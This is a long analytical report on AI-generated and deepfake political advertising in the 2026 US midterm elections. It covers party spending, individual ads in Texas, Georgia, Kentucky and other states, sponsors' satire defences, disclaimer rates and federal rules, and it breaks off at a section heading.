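Republicans told Axios that AI-generated ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials, but the article gives no prices. The saving matters more to sponsors with smaller placement budgets. If an ad with actors and a studio would have cost $50,000 (an invented figure) and AI cut that to the $12,187.50 in the filing, the saving of about $38,000 would be nearly half of the $80,000 media budget. It would be only about 6% of $623,000, the average placement budget for an ad on the October list. Cheap production could allow a small group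 to advertise when it otherwise couldn't, but it matters much less to a super PAC buying weeks of television.

Large sponsors probably care more about speed. Greenwood notes that campaigns and ad-makers often work under tight deadlines set by the election calendar. A conventional shoot needs a location, a crew and a free day. With AI, an editor can make a scene at a desk the same afternoon an opponent says something damaging, and change it the next morning if lawyers object.

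AI can also show scenes that no crew could film. According to the New York Times, as quoted by Political Wire, it let Republicans show their opponents alongside Democrats who divide voters, such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Ad-makers used to paste photographs together or hire look-alikes, and viewers could usually tell. AI has more ordinary uses too, such as the AI-generated handshakes that Rogelberg says replace stock footage.

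Some sponsors use AI to test ads as well as to make them. Republican strategists have used a platform called Aaru, which builds simulated voters and predicts how they would respond to an ad. If a campaign used Aaru to choose an ordinary filmed commercial, the ad would not count as AI-generated because it would contain no AI-made material.

Walker quotes Fred Davis, who runs a Hollywood advertising firm, as telling the New York Times, "It's the year of the AI election." Davis said nearly everyone in the political business was thinking about the subject.

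### Consultants in both parties use AI

In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83% of political professionals used AI tools at least weekly, and nearly half used them several times a day. 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily, compared with 49% of Democrats.

Neither Greenwood nor Axios reports how many people the association surveyed, so the party difference may be less reliable than it looks. With 100 respondents from each party, for example, the margin of error on that 15-point difference would be about 14 points. Consultants who like AI may also have been more willing to answer questions about it.

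Republican consultants were 1.3 times as likely as Democratic ones to use AI daily. Even taken at face value, that difference is far too small to explain why, by October, Republicans had sponsored almost seven times as many of the AI-generated ads on the list as Democrats had.

Republicans also bought more advertising, which explains a little more. In Senate races they accounted for about 58% of ad spending in the two weeks to 11 October. If each party's spending on AI-generated ads were proportional to both its total ad spending and its consultants' daily use of AI, the Republican share would be about 64%. The actual share was 88%. The calculation is crude and leaves out House and governors' races, but the gap is large enough that something else must have made Republicans readier to use AI in their ads.

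### Republican voters and the White House

Travis Ridout attributes the gap to the Republican Party's more favorable view of AI. He told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or even favorably to AI-generated ads because Trump and other Republican leaders have promoted building AI infrastructure.

Polls give this limited support. Gallup found that 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed data centers in their area. The gap fits Ridout's description, but most Republicans were opposed too, and people can oppose a nearby data center without minding AI in ads. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that distrust of AI is the one thing the right and left seem to agree on. She thought Paxton would have done better to rely on Talarico's real quotations alone.

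More direct evidence comes from a September poll of 1,568 likely voters by the AAPC's foundation, in which 95% said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Even if everyone in the other 5% was a Republican, and Republicans made up only 40% of the sample, nearly nine in ten Republicans would still have disapproved. Any support for AI among Republican voters doesn't seem to extend to deepfakes of this kind.

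Ridout's account could still be right about the campaigns, since it depends on what strategists expect from their voters. Strategists may also have reasoned that people who disapprove of a tactic in a survey rarely change their vote over it. But that would also apply to Democratic voters, so it could explain the gap only if the two parties' strategists judged the risk differently.

The White House may have influenced Republican sponsors. Its digital team posts AI-generated images and videos that promote Trump and mock his critics. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the administration's habit was a "normalizing force." When Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, was criticized for a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff that he released in November 2025, he answered, "Our team is doing it just like the White House."

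Collins was defending himself, and pointing to the president is convenient for a Republican. The best-known AI-generated ads of 2023 were also all Republican, although Joe Biden was then president, so the party's interest in the technique can't have come from the White House. But the White House may well have made candidates less embarrassed to use it, which would matter if embarrassment had held them back in 2024.

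### Democratic caution

The Democratic National Committee (DNC) has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, but they may use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official told Axios that the DNC allows Gemini because it works well with the committee's existing tools, and that staff use of AI had risen in 2026 under this policy.

This rule governs the office software that the committee's employees use. It does not apply to candidates, super PACs or the firms that make their ads, and choosing one chatbot over two others does not show that the committee objects to AI. The rule is therefore very unlikely to have kept Democratic AI-generated ads off television.

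Attitudes among Democratic operatives probably mattered more. Many worried about privacy and their own jobs. Larry Huynh, a Democratic strategist, told Axios that many Democrats use AI but many are also skeptical of it, and that he saw less skepticism among Republicans. Still, about half of the Democrats in the consultants' survey used AI every day, and they seem to have been comfortable with it for work that voters never see.

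Democrats had a political reason to avoid publicly using AI in ads. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that the party wanted to require disclosure of AI in campaign ads if it won back Congress. Talarico had tried to ban deepfakes through legislation, so he couldn't easily run one himself.

By October he was using the issue against his opponent. In one ad he walks through a warehouse full of televisions playing the Republicans' AI-generated versions of him, and says he doesn't need AI because the truth about Paxton is bad enough. Another ad carries a notice that humans made it. According to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026), Democrats were betting that voters' concern about fabricated content would make AI a liability for Republicans. This strategy could only work if Democrats mostly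 avoided such ads themselves, which gave them more reason to do so as the campaign went on.

The gap between Republican and other spending on AI-generated ads widened in the autumn. From September to mid-October, Republican spending grew by about $54 million, while all other sponsors together added $2 million to $4 million, allowing for rounding in the published shares. Voters' attitudes to AI are unlikely to have changed much in five weeks, but Republican outside groups were spending heavily on every kind of ad at the time. A few large purchases by one or two of these groups could have produced much of the increase.

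### The ads that Republicans did not pay for

Democrats sponsored 12% of the ads on the October list, or about 26 ads. In September they had sponsored about 18, with an estimated $11 million spent on them. That was about $620,000 per ad, compared with about $507,000 per Republican ad. Few Democratic sponsors used AI, but those who did used it in ads with substantial budgets, not just in cheap online videos.

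The Wesleyan researchers have not described what AI contributed to these ads. Tech Times UK reports that Democrats largely avoided AI-generated attack videos. Many of the 26 ads may therefore have used AI for backdrops, stock-style footage or flattering pictures of the candidate, though this is a guess. Some of the others may have attacked fellow Democrats in primaries.

Talarico's warehouse ad is hard to classify because humans filmed it, but it replays AI-generated clips that his opponents made. The project doesn't say whether it counts ads that show AI-generated content in order to rebut it. If it does, some of the money counted as Democratic spending on AI-generated ads paid for ads that objected to them.

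About 15 of the ads on the October list came from independents and issue groups, whose ads were cheap. In September, such ads made up 9% of the list but 3% of the spending, an average of roughly $160,000 per ad.

An AI ad from a Democrat would not always be counted as Democratic. Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor of New York, ran for mayor of New York City in 2025 as an independent after losing the Democratic primary. One of his ads used AI to show him doing other people's jobs, such as driving a subway train. If the researchers counted that ad, it would be listed under independents.

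### Outside groups and the prices they pay

Republicans' heavier use of outside groups inflates the party's share of the spending, because these groups pay more for the same airtime. Scher (2026), in *The Republican Plan to Buy the Election Got Too Expensive*, argues that this reliance on super PACs had narrowed the party's money advantage.

In the two weeks to 11 October, pro-Republican advertisers in Senate races spent $267 million and aired 146,000 spots on broadcast television. Pro-Democratic advertisers spent $196 million and aired 122,000. That is about $1,830 per broadcast spot for Republicans and $1,610 for Democrats, a difference of 14%. The comparison is rough, and both figures overstate the price of a broadcast spot, because the spending includes streaming and other media.

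Removing a 14% premium from Republican spending on AI-generated ads would lower the party's October share from 88% to about 87%. For prices alone to explain why Republicans accounted for 88% of the spending but 81% of the ads, they would have to have paid about 1.7 times as much per ad as everyone else. Super PACs sometimes pay that much more than candidates in crowded markets, but the Senate figures suggest that the usual difference was much smaller. Prices also can't explain why Republicans sponsored four-fifths of the ads.

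A party whose money is in super PACs could also plausibly find AI more attractive, because a super PAC with a bland name has no reputation to protect. Federal candidates must state in their own television ads that they approve the message, so a voter who dislikes a deepfake knows whom to blame. But the risk of blame did not much deter at least some Republicans. Paxton, Collins, Van Orden and, in New York, Bruce Blakeman all released AI-generated attacks under their own names.

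### Whether the search favors finding Republican ads

An obvious deepfake is easier to find than an AI-generated sunset. If Republicans use AI mostly to attack opponents and Democrats use it mostly to improve background scenery, the list will include too few Democratic ads.

The project broadened its search for ads between May and September. Over that period, the Democratic share of the ads fell from 18% to 11%, and the Republican share rose from 70% to 80%. This is some evidence that the narrower search had not disproportionately missed Democratic ads, because the party's share should have risen if it had.

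The test is weak because the May list had only about six Democratic ads, and because by September the general election campaign had started and more Republicans were attacking Democrats instead of each other. Coders may still have missed the subtlest uses of AI.

The bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, however. The October list had about 178 Republican ads and 26 Democratic ones, so the researchers would have to have missed about 152 more Democratic ads than Republican ones for the parties to be equal. Republicans surely also use AI for things viewers don't notice, such as sunsets. A count of every ad with any AI in it might well show the parties much closer together, given how many consultants on both sides use the tools. But the Republican lead is probably real for ads in which viewers can see the AI.

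## The races and what the ads showed

By June there were so many AI-generated ads in the Texas Senate race that Axios called it a "hotbed". Candidates in both parties had made them since the primaries. The ads became more realistic as the year went on. In January most looked like cartoons, but by September the Republican nominee was promoting a lifelike AI-generated double of his opponent.

### The Texas primaries

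The leading Republicans were incumbent John Cornyn, state attorney general Ken Paxton and congressman Wesley Hunt. In mid-January, Paxton shared a video with AI-generated scenes of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a congresswoman running in the Democratic primary. The narrator says they are opponents in public but "perfectly in step" in private, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Few viewers would have mistaken it for real footage. The Texas Tribune, which reviewed five months of candidates' Facebook and YouTube ads, noted the dancers' unnatural movements and the faceless people behind them. Small text at the end called the AI-generated scenes satire.

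Cornyn used AI against both rivals. On 21 January he posted a video mocking Hunt as a "show dog", with fake clips of him holding a Pomeranian. It was more polished than Paxton's video and had no disclaimer. Cornyn answered the dancing video with one that showed Paxton driving a convertible with two women labeled "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2", a reference to allegations of infidelity. He also depicted James Talarico, Crockett's rival for the Democratic nomination, as a fanged vampire called "Taxula".

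Crockett used AI to make herself look good. An ad she released on 8 February ends with her standing in an enormous crowd. Google's chatbot Gemini identified the image as made with Google's AI, and the Tribune noticed that some faces were blurred. Her campaign replied that the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" but did not say whether it used AI.

### The NRSC's "dramatic reading"

Talarico won the Democratic primary on 3 March. Eight days later, the NRSC, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, released an 85-second online ad in which an AI-generated Talarico looks into the camera and reads out old social media posts that the real Talarico wrote. In one, he called radicalized white men the country's "greatest domestic terrorist threat", and in another he said God is nonbinary, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake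 attack ad* (2026). According to Common Dreams, he wrote the first post in 2021 after a spate of mass shootings of minorities.

The committee also added lines between the posts in which the synthetic Talarico admires what he has just read or is about to read, such as "So true" and "I love this one too". CNN's Daniel Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, found no evidence that the real Talarico had made these comments. A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the committee had only visualized Talarico's own words, but had no comment on the added lines.

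Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that the face and voice were very good, with only a slight mismatch between sound and picture. The ad's design would have made the mismatch harder to see. According to The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops*, the text of each post covers Talarico's mouth while he reads it, and a deep, echoing voice repeats words such as "pronouns".

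An "AI GENERATED" notice was on screen for almost the whole ad, mostly in small, faint type in a bottom corner. Farid missed it the first time he watched.

The NRSC had used the same technique in October 2025 against Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. An ad in Maine used it in April 2026 to show a shirtless, AI-generated Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate, reading posts that the real Platner had written on Reddit 10 to 15 years earlier, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026).

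### Citizens for Sanity and the welcome mat

Over several days in June, Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated ads mocking Talarico. Tuquero found in Meta's ad database that they had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, so someone who scrolled past all six ads would count as six impressions. At an assumed price of $15 per thousand impressions, the Facebook run would have cost about $21,000, and most of the six-figure sum that the group reportedly spent on its campaign with the singing Talarico would have gone elsewhere.

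Besides the parody of "My Favorite Things", the ads included one that showed Talarico as a disheveled street preacher wearing a sign that says God is nonbinary. In another, two women discuss a new language called "Talarico", a joke about his use of the phrase "neighbors with a uterus" when talking about reproductive issues.

In a fourth ad, Talarico sweeps the ground in front of a border fence and rolls out a mat that reads "Everybody is welcome", to cheers from tattooed men with guns. The mat refers to a primary debate on 24 January, when Talarico compared the southern border to a front porch that should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door." According to PolitiFact, he went on to say that the country could welcome immigrants and still keep out people who mean harm. The ad shows him welcoming the kind of people he said the country could keep out.

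PolitiFact had already found that a Paxton ad left out the same half of the sentence, quoting the words "a welcome mat" without using AI. Citizens for Sanity used AI to depict the shortened version, showing Talarico himself laying the mat for a gang.

The song distorts Talarico's views differently, by having him list "changing the gender of all your offspring" among his favorite things. In an interview on 8 June, the day before the ad came out, he said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. The ad's claim that he "loves trans children" does come from something he said on a 2023 podcast. The host asked what he loved besides family and friends, and he named the transgender children who had come to the State Capitol the day before to "advocate for their humanity".

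### Paxton's Bible ad

Paxton won the Republican runoff in late May. The San Antonio Current reported that his campaign released its own deepfake in early September, around the time that Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, another Texas Republican, released one about his opponent. In Paxton's ad, Talarico sits at a desk and appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis. He starts with a pen and ends with crayons, drawing himself with a crown on the pages of an open Bible.

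Most of his lines can be traced to something he said.

| Line in the ad | What Talarico had said | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| In the beginning, God was nonbinary | "God is nonbinary"; God is "both masculine and feminine, and everything in between" | His view of God became a new text for Genesis |
| God wasn't a Christian | He was "a Christian who hates Christianity" | The remark was about himself, not God |
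| "Let there be six genders" | There are "many more than two biological sexes", in fact six | Sexes became genders, and a claim about science became God's command |

The link in the middle row is the loosest. The Advocate reported that the ad left out Talarico's explanation of that remark, in which he said he kept returning to the faith because he found Jesus's teachings more radical than any political or economic philosophy. The last row refers to a 2021 committee hearing on transgender athletes, where Talarico told a colleague that the number had surprised him too and that he was not a scientist, according to the Dallas Observer.

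The ad shows Talarico defacing a Bible to suggest that he replaces scripture with his own ideas. Voters may think he reads the Bible badly, but he cited a passage from Genesis when he called God both masculine and feminine, and he later defended the remark with a verse from Galatians, The Texas Tribune reported.

News organizations disagreed about how much of the monologue was real. Dale Leal wrote that the ad quotes things Talarico said but puts them in an unbelievable setting. Rogelberg called the monologue fabricated. Axios more accurately described it as real remarks whose wording the ad sometimes altered.

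A line of small text about AI appears briefly 20 seconds into the ad. Paxton posted the video on X. Unless someone else paid to promote it, it probably added little to the national spending on AI-generated ads, since his campaign was buying almost no advertising at the time.

In March and June, Talarico left the replies to a spokesman, JT Ennis, who said Talarico's opponents were making deepfakes because they couldn't win on the facts. Talarico answered the Bible ad himself on Instagram a few days after it came out. He said Republicans had no real attacks, so they were "firing up their data centers and making up fake ones" (Shuham, 2026, *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*). He added that the most advanced AI couldn't come up with Paxton's actual scandals. He also told NBC about his attempt to ban political deepfakes. Texas has a law against deceptive ones, but it applies only in the 30 days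 before an election. By October, Talarico had turned his reply to the deepfakes into the ad set in a warehouse of televisions.

### Invented speech in Georgia

Mike Collins's deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff relied less on its target's real words than the Texas ads did. In the video, which Collins's campaign released in November 2025, a fake Ossoff says he just voted to keep the government shut down. He adds that people say this would hurt farmers, but he wouldn't know because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram."

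Collins could have attacked Ossoff's votes in an ordinary ad, since they are on the public record. But the joke about farms isn't based on anything Ossoff said. In it, he appears to admit that he neither knows nor cares whom the shutdown hurts, when opponents can usually only accuse a politician of such indifference. Ossoff's campaign called the video deceptive and later told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would not use deepfakes to put words in opponents' mouths.

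In the general election, the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans, ran a series of ads showing an AI-generated Ossoff getting beauty treatments, to mock his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup. According to an October Axios survey of such ads, the Ossoff ads had no AI disclaimer, and Georgia doesn't require one.

Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of Governor Josh Shapiro says, "This ad was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers." The AI version then says that he fast-tracked data centers in the state right after "they" gave him $5 million in political contributions. The ad discloses its use of AI but still shows Shapiro confessing to something close to taking a bribe.

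Other sponsors mixed real and synthetic footage. In February, the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, edited video of Governor Abigail Spanberger's response to the State of the Union address, adding AI-generated shots of her promising things like "free stuff for illegals". The script is too crude to fool many people, but the same editing could mislead more viewers with a subtler script.

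### An imitated voice in Massachusetts

Brian Shortsleeve, one of three Republicans in the race, posted a radio-style ad about Governor Maura Healey on Instagram on 20 January, the day she announced her re-election campaign. His caption said one of her radio ads might sound like this if she were honest, according to WBUR's *Republican candidate for Mass. governor uses AI-assisted ad in unregulated landscape* (2026).

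The imitation of Healey's voice begins as a real campaign announcement might, with pride in her accomplishments. It then takes credit for a list of failures: some of the country's highest electricity rates, more than 5,000 employers closing, and the state's ranking of "50th out of 50 in job growth". Apart from the proud tone, these are ordinary attack lines that Shortsleeve could have read himself.

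The voice has "an almost imperceptible robotic tinge", according to WSHU's *AI campaign ad tests limits of 'deepfakes' in Massachusetts elections* (2026), and the ad doesn't disclose the use of AI. Shortsleeve's campaign confirmed that it had used AI when reporters asked. For a listener who missed the caption, the only clue that the voice was fake would have been the script, in which the governor makes an unlikely boast about driving out employers.

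Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat seeking his former House seat in Illinois, ran an ad that used similar technology with the speaker's cooperation. Cancer had weakened former congressman Bobby Rush's vocal cords, so he endorsed Jackson in an AI-enhanced voice. The Times reporter Tiffany Hsu gave this example in an interview with Glueck, *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. A count of ads "generated or enhanced" with AI would still include Jackson's.

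### False company in Maine, Michigan and New York

Some ads attack a candidate without misquoting anyone. In the Maine governor's race, the ad that shows Barack Obama patting a Republican on the back relies on the picture alone, because many Republican voters see Obama's approval as a reason to vote against someone.

Front Line Action's ad against Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan includes a fabricated family photo of him with the left-wing podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. In another scene, El-Sayed plays a board game like Risk with Piker and his own half-sister, Eman Abdelhadi. The game's cards have phrases like "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

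This ad had one of the clearest disclaimers of the campaign, both written and spoken. Viewers could learn from it that the photo was fake, but not how close El-Sayed is to Piker or whether anyone in the picture ever said what is on the cards.

Bruce Blakeman's video of Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani uses the same method in a lighter tone. It shows the two gardening and riding bikes together, and 404 Media's *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* compares them to a couple in a commercial for prescription medication. Blakeman's caption offers "delusion pills" for the cost of living. The ad exaggerates a real association, since Hochul and Mamdani are both Democrats who deal with each other as governor and mayor.

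### Open caricature

The NRSC, which made the lifelike AI version of Talarico, also attacked the Democratic Senate candidates in Michigan with an ad in the style of a video game, according to Axios. The ad presumably came out before the August primary, since it targeted more than one candidate. Viewers wouldn't mistake it for news footage, so the committee was evidently willing to use AI whether or not the result looked real.

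The best-known caricatures came from the race for mayor of Los Angeles. *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026) describes a viral ad that shows candidate Spencer Pratt as Batman, fighting California's political establishment while an imitation of Marco Rubio's voice cheers him on. In New York, Blakeman's campaign made an ad about a Tooth Fairy who can no longer afford her job under Hochul. Harry Dunn, a Democrat running for Congress in Maryland, used AI for one brief shot of men in suits labeled "Crypto" and "AIPAC" throwing golden basketballs in a carnival game.

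An April ad about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, is harder to classify because its story is an obvious joke but Brown looks real. The ad, from a Republican super PAC, shows him as the last guest at a birthday party, picking at the cake and pocketing a noisemaker while his hosts wish he would leave. The narrator says, "Party's over, Sherrod." The joke is that Brown lost his seat in 2024 and wants to return. His spokeswoman complained of "false advertisements with fake images". Franz told Shuham that the ad showed him how much a campaign could do by putting an opponent in a simple scene that makes its point.

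The most ordinary-looking deepfakes may be the hardest for viewers to notice. In Kentucky's 6th congressional district, No Going Back PAC, which had backing from Trump's super PAC, made several deepfakes of the Democrat Zach Dembo. In one, he just stares into the camera. Dembo said he had expected his opponents to lie about his record, "but I did not expect them to lie about my appearance."

### Attacks within a party

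Republicans also used AI-generated ads against one another. In Georgia's primary for governor, Brad Raffensperger showed his rivals firing guns wildly into the air and fighting with padded poles. Burt Jones, another candidate, made an entirely AI-generated ad in which his runoff opponent shovels money into a furnace.

The harshest exchange was in Kentucky's 4th district, where Congressman Thomas Massie, a frequent critic of Trump, faced Ed Gallrein, whom Trump had endorsed. Each side's ads accused the other's candidate of disloyalty to the president. Super PACs, not the campaigns, made the two most notorious ads, as WKMS reported in *AI ‘deepfake’ ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026).

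In early April, the pro-Massie Kentucky 4th PAC released an ad in which Trump fires at the enemy from a foxhole while Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL, runs away. The ad had no apparent AI disclaimer. About a month later, MAGA KY, which supported Gallrein, answered with an ad that begins "Thomas Massie caught in a throuple!" In fake security footage and tabloid-style photos, Massie holds hands with the Democratic congresswomen Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, and the three check into a hotel. White text at the bottom reads, "This satirical ad was created with artificial intelligence."

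A retired colonel, speaking for Gallrein's side, called the foxhole ad a "Disneyland AI cartoon" that branded a decorated veteran a coward. Massie called the hotel ad "beyond the pale". Both ads apparently ran on television. Independent groups owned them, so the candidates could not withdraw them.

By 5 May, Kentucky 4th PAC had spent nearly $2 million on ads attacking Gallrein, and MAGA KY had spent $4.5 million since the previous summer on ads attacking Massie. These sums cover all the groups' attack ads, not just those with AI. Six days later, Axios' *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* (2026) put MAGA KY's spending at $5.6 million. If the two figures cover the same things, the group spent about $1.1 million in the week after the hotel ad became news, though some of that may have gone to other ads.

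### Where the ads ran, and which races got the money

The 220 ads on the Wesleyan researchers' October list ran in 34 states, an average of six or seven per state. Citizens for Sanity released about that many against Talarico in a few days. The offices ranged from the Senate down to the Texas legislature, where Kat Wall, a Republican challenger, used fake versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to mock her opponent's voting record. National coverage was much narrower, with Axios's October survey describing ads from six races, each in a different state.

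No one has published a ranking of races by spending on AI-generated ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) divides the ads by party and by whether they had a disclaimer, but not by contest. The researchers could probably produce one by sorting their list by contest.

Total ad spending on a race doesn't measure how much went to AI-generated ads. Ohio had the most expensive Senate race in early October, but the share spent on AI-generated ads could have been large or close to zero. MAGA Inc. planned to spend at least $10 million in Texas, half of it against Talarico, but it could have spent all of that on conventional ads.

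Media attention is also a poor guide to spending. Texas may well have had the most AI-generated ads, and it had some of the most famous. But several of the famous ones first appeared as online posts, which reporters could describe at length whether or not anyone paid to promote them.

### The argument over satire

Sponsors who defended their deepfakes usually said either that viewers could tell the scenes were fake or that the substance was real.

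A video from Dan Patrick's campaign showed his Democratic opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a University of Texas football game, cheering, "Soda tax, brisket tax, happiness tax!" The picture then widened to show an oddly shaped football field. Goodwin filed a police report on 19 September, accusing Patrick of breaking the state's deepfake law. His spokesman answered that the videos were parodies and that none had come out within the law's 30-day period. Blakeman likewise called an ad satire when New York Democrats complained that it lacked the required label. This can help legally because many states are more lenient toward clearly satirical content.

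Goodwin's double is convincing, so Patrick's defense depends on viewers noticing that no real candidate would campaign for a happiness tax. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Tribune that many people don't pay that much attention because they are busy and scrolling quickly. In her experience, they often mistake parody for the real thing. She said the makers of fake ads are too often happy for people to take them literally.

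Massie made a similar point about the hotel ad, which he called an insult to older voters "who don't know that AI exists" and would think he had really gone on the date. He also said the ad was ridiculous enough to backfire. Both could be true of different viewers, but Massie was not a neutral judge. Some political operatives told Axios that most voters can now tell what is real.

Oregon's disclosure law uses the test of whether "a reasonable person would believe" that the depiction is of a real individual. This is easy to apply to Jonathan Lockwood's campaign videos. In one, Governor Tina Kotek's eyes glow red while she torments children, and a congresswoman has claws. OPB (2026) observed that it is hard to imagine anyone believing these scenes took place. The test is less helpful when a reasonable person would believe only part of an ad. Anyone can see that Talarico did not film himself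 drawing in a Bible with crayons to help his opponent, but a viewer may still think he said that God created six genders.

The NRSC defended its Talarico video by saying the substance was real. Shortsleeve's spokeswoman combined that defense with the claim of parody, saying there was "nothing funny or fake about its substance". Farid disagreed that accurate words are enough. He told Dale that seeing a candidate read his posts aloud "lands differently" from reading them, and that one could reasonably call the result deceptive. The posts in the NRSC video were at least several years old, and they don't show whether Talarico still stands by them. An AI-generated Talarico who smiles as he reads them in 2026 appears to stand by every word.

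Front Line Action offered a looser version of this defense, telling CNN that its ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in records about him and people "associated with or supportive of his campaign". The cards in the ad could therefore reflect what someone else said, although the ad shows El-Sayed playing the game.

The two defenses are hard to combine for the same ad. Viewers are supposed to disbelieve the scene but believe the words, yet the same synthetic person speaks both the real quotations and the invented ones in the same voice. A general notice that an ad contains AI doesn't identify which quotations are real. Wall's campaign said it dealt with this by using AI only for points it could document and by citing its sources in the ad.

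Sponsors can fairly reply that real footage misleads people too. Another Paxton commercial used a genuine clip of Talarico talking about six biological sexes but cut it off before he said that the number had surprised him. The Dallas Observer judged it "not honest". But viewers who doubt an edited clip can look for the full recording of the hearing, which they can't do with a synthetic scene because there is no original.

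Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that the main harm would come less from people believing fakes than from politicians dismissing real recordings as deepfakes. Some politicians are already preparing for such disputes. Hsu said they record every event they attend so that they have an accurate record of what they said.

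## Disclosure rules and how often ads carried a disclaimer

Most of the AI-generated ads the Wesleyan researchers found carried no AI disclaimer. The share that did was 48% in May, 31% in September and, as Greenwood reports, 27% in October.

| List published | Ads on the list | With a disclaimer | Ads added since the previous list | Added ads with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | 16 (48%) | – | – |
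| 4 September | 164 | 51 (31%) | 131 | 35 (27%) |
| 15 October | 220 | 59 or 60 (27%) | 56 | 8 or 9 (about 15%) |

The numbers of labeled ads are the published percentages multiplied by the totals, assuming that no ad was removed from the list. The list gained labeled ads, but it gained unlabeled ones much faster.

In September, 78% of spending on AI-generated ads, or about $62 million, went to ads without a disclaimer, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. That is an average of about $552,000 per unlabeled ad and $345,000 per labeled one, so the unlabeled ads can't have been mainly obscure online videos.

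Many of these ads needed no disclaimer, so a missing one does not mean that the sponsor broke the law. Viewers may not have noticed the disclaimers that did appear. The published percentages don't distinguish the faint type in the corner of the NRSC's Talarico video from the spoken notice in Front Line Action's ad.

### Why the share fell

Much of the fall in how often ads carried a disclaimer is probably due to the researchers broadening their search after May. Earlier, they had relied on disclaimers to find ads, so they were more likely to find ads that had them.

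Suppose sponsors ran 100 AI-generated ads and labeled 20 of them. A search that found all 20 labeled ads and 20 of the unlabeled ones would give a disclaimer rate of 50%. If coders then found another 34 unlabeled ads, the rate would drop to 27%, even though sponsors' labeling had not changed. If this is roughly what happened, the true rate was below 27%, because the ads still missing are mostly unlabeled.

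The broader search also included more ads without deepfakes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) says that most states with AI campaign laws require labels only on ads that show a candidate doing or saying something that never happened. An AI-generated sunset would not need a label in those states.

Sponsors may have become less willing to label their ads too. In a survey of consultants that FiftyPlusOne cites, 68% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats said it would be ethical to make an ad entirely with AI if it was disclosed. Only 20% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats said it would be ethical without disclosure. But many of the listed ads used AI for only part of their imagery, and their makers may have thought a label unnecessary.

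Only about 15% of the ads that the researchers added between early September and mid-October had a disclaimer. The rate should have risen in the fall because many of the state laws apply only in the last 90 or 60 days before an election, periods that began on 5 August and 4 September. Some of the ads may have been older ones that the researchers found late, but the figure is little evidence that the laws were changing what sponsors did.

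### The federal position

No federal law or regulation required a disclaimer on AI-generated political ads in 2026. Two agencies had considered the matter in 2024.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law in races for Congress and the presidency. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to write a rule applying an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to deepfakes. The FEC declined in 2024 to start writing one, as Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* notes. It instead issued an interpretation saying that the ban applies regardless of the technology used.

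That ban applies only to candidates and their agents, and only when they pose as speaking for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. A deepfake might violate it if viewers took it for the opponent's own ad, but the case is much weaker if the ad names its real sponsor. The ban also doesn't cover outside groups that act independently of a candidate, and they probably paid for most of the AI-generated ads on television. The commission lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, and without one it cannot make rules or open enforcement cases.

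The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, voted three to two in July 2024 to propose a disclosure rule. Stations would have had to ask each political advertiser whether an ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, disclose that on air and in their public files. The proposal covered radio and broadcast, cable and satellite television, but not streaming or social media. The FCC never adopted it, and Brendan Carr, who had voted against it, became chairman in January 2025.

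The FCC has acted against AI in telephone calls, where its powers are clearer. It fined the consultant behind the fake Biden robocall $6 million, according to *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* (The Dallas Express, 2026).

Congress has not passed a law requiring political ads to disclose their use of AI. Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, introduced the REAL Political Advertisements Act in 2023 to create such a requirement. Neither chamber voted on it, according to Political Bytes (2026). In May 2024, a Senate committee approved two related bills, one requiring disclaimers and the other banning deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates, but the full Senate did not vote on either.

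### Which ads a television station can refuse

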